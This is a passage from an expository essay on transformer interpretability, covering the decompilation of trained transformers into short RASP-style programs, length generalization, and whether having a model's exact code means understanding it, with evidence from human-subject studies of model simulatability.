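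Layer normalization gets in the way of this. It subtracts a vector's mean and then divides by the standard deviation, which depends on all the terms at once. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division with almost no effect on the network's answers:

$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta\;\;\longrightarrow\;\;(x-\bar x)\,\gamma'+\beta .$$

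If the assumption holds strictly, the D-RASP program gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer. In practice, the researchers learn the constants $\gamma'$ and check how often the answers change.

### From 16 million lines to three

The exact program is far too long to read, because each route through the network gets its own variable. With four heads per layer, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. The two variables at the start become 10 after the first layer's heads and 20 after its feed-forward part, which the method splits into one operation per variable. By the last of four layers, each head compares 2,000 variables with one another, which makes four million pairs. The whole program would have 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues calculated this number from a formula without writing the program out.

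Pruning proceeds in stages. First, every connection between two modules gets a gate. Closing the gate replaces what passes through it with a constant, so the connection carries no information about the input. Training adjusts the gates and constants to keep the predictions close to the original network's while closing as many gates as possible. Each connection corresponds to many lines of the full program, so this stage removes most of the program with little compute. Later stages prune individual routes, then individual pairs of variables.

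The last step tries to replace the remaining matrices and feed-forward operations with simple ones from a library, such as "same token" or "one position back". Huang and colleagues measure match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the original network make the same prediction at every scored position. They count at least 90% as a success and choose the shortest program that reaches it.

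The network with 16 million potential lines had learned to find the most frequent letter in a string. With clearer names, its final program is:

```
frequencies = aggregate(no selector, tokens)
scores      = project(frequencies, same token)
prediction  = softmax(scores)
```

Without a selector, the head attends equally to all tokens so far. For the string "obro", between a start token and a separator, o makes up 2/6 of the tokens, and b and r make up 1/6 each. `project` ignores the special tokens and multiplies the letters' shares by 10,000 to score the possible answers. The letter o gets about 3,333, while b and r get about 1,667 each, so softmax picks o. A one-layer network trained on the same task produced an equivalent program, which had only 56 lines to begin with.

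This task is easier than the "most frequent" task in the work on Transformer Programs, where the model must list all the symbols in order of frequency.

### The length-generalization conjecture

Huang and colleagues wanted to test an idea about why some transformers handle inputs longer than any they trained on. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on an algorithmic task is likely to do this under three conditions:

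- A single transformer can represent the correct rule for the next token at every input length.
- The rule is simple enough to write in RASP-L, a version of RASP restricted to operations that transformers learn easily.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on other inputs.

Suppose the task is to say whether a string has more 1s or 0s. If every training string had more 1s, a program that always answered 1 would fit the data and be shorter than one that counts.

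Counting from one number to another meets the conditions. The model finds the two numbers, adds 1 to its latest output, and stops at the second number. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 150. In their usual form, parity and addition have no known short RASP-L program, and models trained on them did not generalize to longer inputs. When the researchers changed the format of the inputs and intermediate steps so that short programs existed, the models did generalize. This is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated tasks, because the underlying problem stayed the same.

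The conjecture predicts only how a trained network behaves. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the network's weights resemble those of a compiled program. Extracting programs is a way to find out whether the network runs one.

Later work replaced RASP-L with the counting language C-RASP, which allows proofs about which tasks qualify. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls this the most predictive account known, but points out that no method can compute, for every C-RASP program, a bound on the input lengths that training needs to cover. A task can therefore qualify and still require impractically long training examples.

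### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They tried many combinations of settings and kept the network that generalized best for each task, along with some others for comparison.

Eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks produced networks that generalized. The method decompiled every network in this set that generalized and none that did not. The other three tasks were addition, parity, and copying strings with repeated symbols. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists the same three as having no known RASP-L program, and gets better results on longer inputs with transformers that can repeat their layers as often as a problem requires. Addition is a poor test of the conjecture, though, because even the best network had not learned the task and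 got only 50% of cases right at training lengths.

The networks had to list every symbol that could come next in strings from 17 formal languages. Networks for 14 of the languages generalized, and the method decompiled nine of those networks. Of the nine resulting programs, one is a constant and two only look up which symbols may follow the current one, so these three provide little evidence about attention.

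The method failed on the other five generalizing networks because their answers changed too much without true layer normalization. One of the five was trained on correctly nested brackets up to three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, so it probably failed at three because of that particular network rather than the difficulty of the language. Another was trained on a language that depends on the last symbol other than a 2, a kind of rule that C-RASP cannot express.

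The link between generalizing and decompiling is also less strict than the first set of networks suggests. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random seeds for each of the eight successful tasks, with the same architecture for all ten:

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 |
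| Counting | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 |
| Reversal, no repeated symbols | 8 | 9 |

At least three networks produced programs but did not generalize, and three others generalized without producing a program. Both columns use a cutoff of 90%, so some of these exceptions may be networks that scored just below it.

Some failures occur because the program has to match a network's erratic behavior on long inputs. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect at training lengths but failed on longer inputs, and tried to match them only at training lengths. This worked for three of them. For the other three, the match stayed close to zero once a constant replaced the division in layer normalization, even though the networks' answers were almost all correct at training lengths.

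### Sorting, brackets and copying

The sorting network writes the sorted list one number at a time. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, it first attends to the smallest number and writes 4. Its single head then attends most to numbers slightly larger than the one just written, which gives 9, 10 and 15. No number in the list is larger than 15, so attention spreads out, and a feed-forward operation turns this into the signal to stop. The network can use its own previous output, which makes the task easier than it is for a Transformer Program, which has to get each output position right without access to the others.

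The program for brackets up to four deep also uses equal attention, which gives only the share of each symbol. The start token occurs exactly once, so its share shows how much a single symbol counts for. Another opening bracket is allowed if

$$\text{share of ( } - \text{ share of ) } < 4\times\text{share of the start token}.$$

After two opening brackets, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and 2/3 is less than 4 × 1/3. After four, the shares are 4/5 and 1/5, and 4/5 equals 4 × 1/5, so a fifth opening bracket is not allowed.

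To copy strings without repeated symbols, the network uses an induction head, like the in-context learning program described earlier. In the extracted program, "one position back" is a single rule, whereas a Transformer Program usually lists it position by position.

On a harder copying task, in which single symbols may repeat but pairs may not, the learned program changed during training. A version saved partway through matched the two symbols of a pair separately and added the scores. By the end, the network combined three neighboring symbols into one variable with more than 4,000 possible values. Both versions were almost always right, even on long inputs, so continued training can make a program harder to read without making it more accurate.

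### Learned decompilers and recurrent networks

Another approach is to train a second network to translate weights into code. Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, and Thurnherr and Riesen, whose results appear in the first section, tried this on networks compiled by Tracr. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler adapts the design of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. It takes in each weight matrix as one token and writes the program line by line. 73% of its programs behaved like the originals when it continued from its own earlier lines, but only 41% did when it was given the correct beginning of the program at every step. One likely reason is that many different programs do the same thing, and a decompiler that has started writing one of them needs to finish that one.

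Michaud and colleagues extracted programs from networks trained in the ordinary way, but these were recurrent networks. A recurrent network applies the same two functions at every step:

$$h_i=f(h_{i-1},x_i),\qquad y_i=g(h_i).$$

If the memory vector $h$ takes only a limited number of distinct values, the network is a finite state machine, and two lookup tables describe it completely. The extracted Python program is a loop around formulas for these tables, so it runs on inputs of any length. The method, MIPS, solved about half of its tasks, but it was tested only on tasks that the networks had learned perfectly.

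MIPS also scales poorly with the number of bits $b$ that the memory stores, because it tries every way of assigning the $2^b$ clusters of memory vectors to strings of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about $2\times10^{13}$ for four.

### Comparison with constrained training

Constrained training has a clear advantage in exactness, because the code of a Transformer Program agrees with the hard model on every allowed input. A pruned D-RASP program only has to agree with its network on 90% of randomly sampled inputs. Average agreement was 95%, but two of the published programs fell to 80% and 86% after the last step, which substitutes simple operations. Even a program that matched its network much more closely could miss errors as rare as those of the histogram programs discussed earlier.

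D-RASP programs are much shorter, usually under 15 lines compared with hundreds for a Transformer Program, but each line can contain a lot. The sorting program has five lines, one of which depends on a matrix with more than 22,000 entries. Another line is a small neural network, which Huang and colleagues explain by looking at its outputs for sample inputs. Across all their programs, the library replaced only 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of feed-forward ones. For the rest, a person has to look for a pattern in the numbers. Even short code in RASP itself can be slow to read, and Thurnherr and Riesen note that a person can take several minutes to work out what 5 to 12 lines do.

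The ordinary networks handled up to 150 symbols. No published Transformer Program for an algorithmic task handles many more than 40, and most handle only 8 or 16. However, Friedman and colleagues also trained programs to find names and classify text, while Huang and colleagues tested only synthetic tasks.

Constrained training also produces code when the model has learned the wrong thing. A Transformer Program that sorts using rough heuristics still converts into Python, and someone can trace its mistakes. Huang and colleagues argue that a network that does not generalize probably does not contain a short RASP program, so nobody should expect to extract one. This is reasonable, but it means their method tends to fail on the networks whose errors most need explaining.

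The main advantage of decompiling a transformer after training is that it needs no special architecture. A Transformer Program has to be trained from scratch under its constraints, so that method cannot explain an existing model. Huang and colleagues' method applies to standard transformers, although so far only to small ones that each learned a single task and use GPT-2's position encoding. They think a simple RASP program is unlikely to express a whole language model, because the model's training data require so much varied knowledge. Researchers have found induction heads in real language models, so Huang and colleagues think such a model might still contain small programs for particular tasks, but they have not yet tried to extract any.

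## Does having the exact code amount to understanding the model?

Friedman and colleagues write in their abstract that Transformer Programs are "easy to interpret". At the end of the same paper they ask whether programs really are easier to understand than networks, and concede that learned ones "can still be complicated and non-intuitive". The idea that exact code brings understanding depends on three premises:

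1. The code gives the same outputs as the model.
2. A person can read each part of the code.
3. Anyone who can read every part of a program understands the whole.

If all three are true, anyone who has the code can understand the model. The claim about outputs holds for the hard model, on inputs it can accept. People can read most of the parts, though some mean little on their own. Understanding the parts is enough to understand the whole in very small programs, but not in larger ones.

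### Why exact code is attractive

Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. Friedman and colleagues share this motivation. They point out that the usual ways of explaining ordinary transformers, such as looking at attention patterns, give only partial insight and have sometimes misled researchers. Exact code can't misdescribe the model the way an explanation added afterwards can, because running the code gives the same answers as the model.

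*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, these patients would have received less of the treatment that had protected them. A test on past records would not have caught the problem, because asthma patients in those records did die less often, but someone who could see the rule could have questioned it.

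Rudin's advice helps only if people can interpret the model, and exact conversion does not guarantee that they can interpret a program with hundreds of lines.

### One behavior, several programs

Giving the same outputs is a weak requirement. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for recognizing a rearranged list of numbers, and they give nearly the same answers even though some use sorting and others use counting. Exact conversion guarantees more, because the code also reproduces every intermediate value of the hard model.

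In ordinary networks, many explanations can fit even the intermediate values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which returns 1 if its two inputs differ. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers by themselves. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fit their activity. The labels can describe quite different methods, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or looking for the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately. In a wider set of networks, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

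A Transformer Program's code avoids this ambiguity by giving each variable its own coordinates, so nobody has to guess which numbers represent it. The ambiguity returns when a reader tries to summarize the code. Under the definition Sun and Toneva use, a complete account of a network's working parts always counts as an interpretation of it, but they remark that such an account is not very useful. A useful interpretation leaves out details, and the more it leaves out, the more networks it fits.

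Sun and Toneva also developed a test of whether two networks share an interpretation that doesn't require finding the interpretation first. They copy one network, changing parts that don't affect its answers, and check whether the copies' internal vectors resemble the original's more closely than the other network's vectors do. A score near 1 means this comparison cannot distinguish the two networks. The four sorting programs averaged 0.43 among themselves, but only 0.01 when compared with the two counting programs. Two networks can therefore share part of a method, and their answers alone would not show how much.

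### Can a person read every part?

Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Many parts of a Transformer Program meet this standard, such as a head that copies the previous token. Readers can explain other parts only after some investigation. When a lookup table outputs 13, for example, they have to find out which inputs produce that value and which later modules use it.

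The classifier's weights are the hardest parts to explain individually. Lipton warns that weights can seem intuitive and still mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

The repaired histogram program has a similar problem. In the trace by Lee and colleagues described earlier, the correct count of seven adds most to the score for the answer 6, and the total score is highest for 7 only because of the sum of counts, 49. The count and the sum tend to rise together, so training can give one of them strange weights as long as the other's weights compensate.

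A person could write much clearer weights that use only the count. For a count of $c$, let the score of each possible answer $y$ be

$$s_y=yc-\frac{y^2}{2}.$$

The answer that equals the count then always gets the highest score. For a count of 7, the answer 7 gets 49 − 24.5 = 24.5 and the answer 6 gets 42 − 18 = 24. In the learned program, the weight on the count is about 1.25 for the answer 6 and −1.00 for the answer 7, so a higher count by itself raises the score for 6 and lowers the score for 7.

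The histogram programs from before the repair also contain the count and the sum of counts, so someone who read only these two operations could not tell a program that makes mistakes from one that is right on every input in its domain.

### From the parts to the whole

Lipton's stricter standard, simulatability, requires that a person be able to work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. By this standard, no type of model is inherently interpretable, and a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

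Surveys of the field also separate the two standards. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable, but a decomposable model is simulatable only if a person can reason about it as a whole. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that no one could work out a decision by thought alone from a very large number of simple rules. Researchers who want simulatable decision trees therefore limit the trees' depth, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

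The small in-context learning program meets Lipton's stricter standard. It has only two heads, and a reader can follow both through an eight-token input in a single table. The frequency-ranking programs, which list symbols from most to least frequent, are far too large to follow this way. The first one that Lee and colleagues examined has 2,145 lines and 96 heads and lookup tables. For an input of seven symbols and a start token, a reader would have to work out 96 results at each of eight positions, or 768 in all. The classifier then adds up 99 contributions for each possible answer. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly argues that a system can be fully open to inspection and still be too complicated for inspection to help anyone.

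### The sorting program

Size is not the only obstacle. The sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined has only about 300 lines. One of its heads looks for a 1 anywhere in the input when the model is filling the first or second place, and for a 4 when it is filling any of the next four places.

The classifier counts each match as evidence for outputting that number in that place. This rule is easy to read, but it is often wrong, and other evidence then has to outweigh it. For the list 0, 0, 1, it favors a 1 in the first two places, where the sorted list has 0s. For 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, it favors a 4 in four places, but only the last of these should have a 4.

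Someone who understands an ordinary sorting routine can explain why it always works. In the hand-written Transformer Program for sorting, for example, running totals show which places each symbol fills. There may be no such explanation for the learned program. Similar programs in the tests by Lee and colleagues sorted more than 99.8% of lists correctly but got a few wrong, so no sound argument could show that they always work.

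In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, which requires understanding how the lines produce the result as well as being able to read them. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on particular data and hardware. A person can have any one of these without the others.

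A reader who has the sorting program's code still does not know which algorithm it carries out. Creel discusses a similar problem in climate models, where programmers add kludges, local fixes that make the software work but have no basis in theory. These can obscure the algorithm the programmers set out to write. The sorting program never had a planned algorithm, and many of its rules resemble kludges.

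If training never produced a neat algorithm, a reader of the code hasn't missed one, and the code may be close to the shortest accurate description of the model. But someone who wants to know which lists the program will get wrong still has to run it. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif notes that people use "transparency" both for a property of a system and for the situation of the person trying to understand it. Exact conversion guarantees something about the system, but how much a reader can understand also depends on the reader.

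### Correct counts, wrong answers

Lee and colleagues traced the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 through two frequency-ranking programs. The symbol 4 occurs four times, 3 occurs twice and 1 occurs once, so the correct answer is 4, 3, 1. The first program returned 4, 4, 1. The second, from a later training run with more data and more examples of ties, returned 4, 1, 1.

Both programs get the second place wrong even though the counts in the trace are correct. At that place, one head in the first program counts the 4s and gets four. A head in the second program counts the 3s and gets two. The classifier then scores the possible answers:

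| Contribution | First program: answer 3 | First program: answer 4 | Second program: answer 3 | Second program: answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The count | −8.584 | −1.445 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| **Total** | 7.310 | **14.353** | 9.036 | **13.771** |

Apart from the count of 4s, everything in the first program slightly favors the correct answer, 3. For every 4 in the input, the count subtracts about 2.15 points from the score for 3 but only 0.36 from the score for 4. This seems to make no sense for second place, because the more 4s there are, the more likely 4 is to belong in first place. The reason may be that the head follows the same rule at the first and second places, and the classifier uses the same weights everywhere. Favoring 4 when there are many 4s makes sense in first place, but the same preference also applies in second place.

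The second program's head counts 3s because the second symbol of the input happens to be a 3. The input's second symbol has no special connection to the symbol that should come second in the answer. The count lowers the correct answer's score by 8.129 points and raises the score of the answer 1 by 2.142, and 1 ends up with the highest score.

These traces explain two wrong answers in detail, but they don't show that the programs would have been right without these counts. The same count can also feed into later heads and tables, whose contributions are part of "everything else". Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not recover the full ranking algorithm of either program. In Creel's terms, they know what happened in particular runs but not which algorithm each program carries out.

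### Is a shorter program easier to read?

The second ranking program has 2,022 lines, 123 fewer than the first, but it has the same number of heads and tables and is no easier to explain. The line counts also leave out the classifier's weights, which determined both wrong answers above.

The amount of work needed to trace one input may matter more than the length of the code. Lipton points out that a decision tree can be very large even though each input follows only one path through it. In a Transformer Program, every head and table runs at every position, and only the branches inside them differ between inputs, so a reader can't skip any head or table.

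In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people recruited online to each work out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network by hand. Participants used a diagram for the tree and step-by-step arithmetic for the other two. The researchers counted the operations each model performed on an input. In one tree, one input took 17 operations and another took 32 because it followed a longer path.

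People took longer with models that needed more operations. Accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. The researchers suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations, but only the neural networks were that large, so the difficulty could also come from the type of model. In six earlier studies they cite, with 900 participants in total, people took longer to use more complex sets of rules but were not clearly less accurate.

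### Predicting what a model will do

After calculating an output, each participant in this study had to say what the model would do if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for working through them again. The table shows the results for the 930 people who passed a basic addition check and said they had made a full effort. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

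| Model | Correct for the original input | Correct after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

For the neural network, people did better than chance when they worked through every calculation, but not when they had to predict the effect of a change. This is direct evidence that someone can follow each step of a model without understanding how it behaves. Arithmetic mistakes may explain part of the result, since 40% had already got the original output wrong.

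*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Each person saw a model with either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. Everyone got the same price predictions, so only the presentation differed.

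People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what the model would predict. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights of the eight-input model did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Showing people more of a model can therefore make its predictions harder to guess.

Seeing the weights also made some mistakes harder to spot. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, which suggests the extra detail had distracted people.

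These participants were not programmers and didn't have a debugger or hours to study the model, so the results may not carry over to an expert reading Python. But a learned program is far more complex than an eight-input linear model. The classifier of the first ranking program alone uses 99 variables.

Friedman et al. and Lee et al. support their claims about reading programs mainly with examples they worked through themselves, already knowing the tasks and the architecture. A test with other readers would be stronger evidence. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey that asked people for a formula's output and, separately, how the formula behaves when one variable changes within a range. Researchers could ask people or language models the same two questions about a Transformer Program, with a new list as the input and one changed symbol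 as the variation.

### What readers can do with the code

The main reply to these doubts is that code is useful even to someone who does not fully understand it. A reader can pause the program at any line and see the value of every variable, each of which has a name and a known source. Friedman and colleagues used a debugger this way on the sorting program and found heads in two layers that work together. Tracing a value back through an ordinary transformer is much harder.

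Someone who reads the code can also make a general prediction from one error. A reader who knows that the unrepaired histogram program has no label for 7 can tell, without running those inputs, that it will fail whenever any symbol occurs seven times.

Checking a program on every input in a small domain gives a different kind of assurance. The repaired histogram programs are right on all 335,922 inputs in their domain, whether or not anyone can explain their weights. *Beyond transparency* contrasts two ways of justifying trust in an algorithm. One is to show how its internal workings produce its outputs. The other, computational reliabilism, which Durán develops, does not depend on what people can show about those workings. A complete check fits computational reliabilism better because it requires no understanding of the code.

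Reading the code has also helped with repairs, but less often than one might expect. The histogram repair drew on the code, because the missing label explained why the training data needed larger counts, but someone could have arrived at the same change from the failing input without reading the program. For frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues added ties to the training data because an earlier analysis had shown that many wrong answers involved ties. They analyzed the code only later, and they report no repair based on that analysis.
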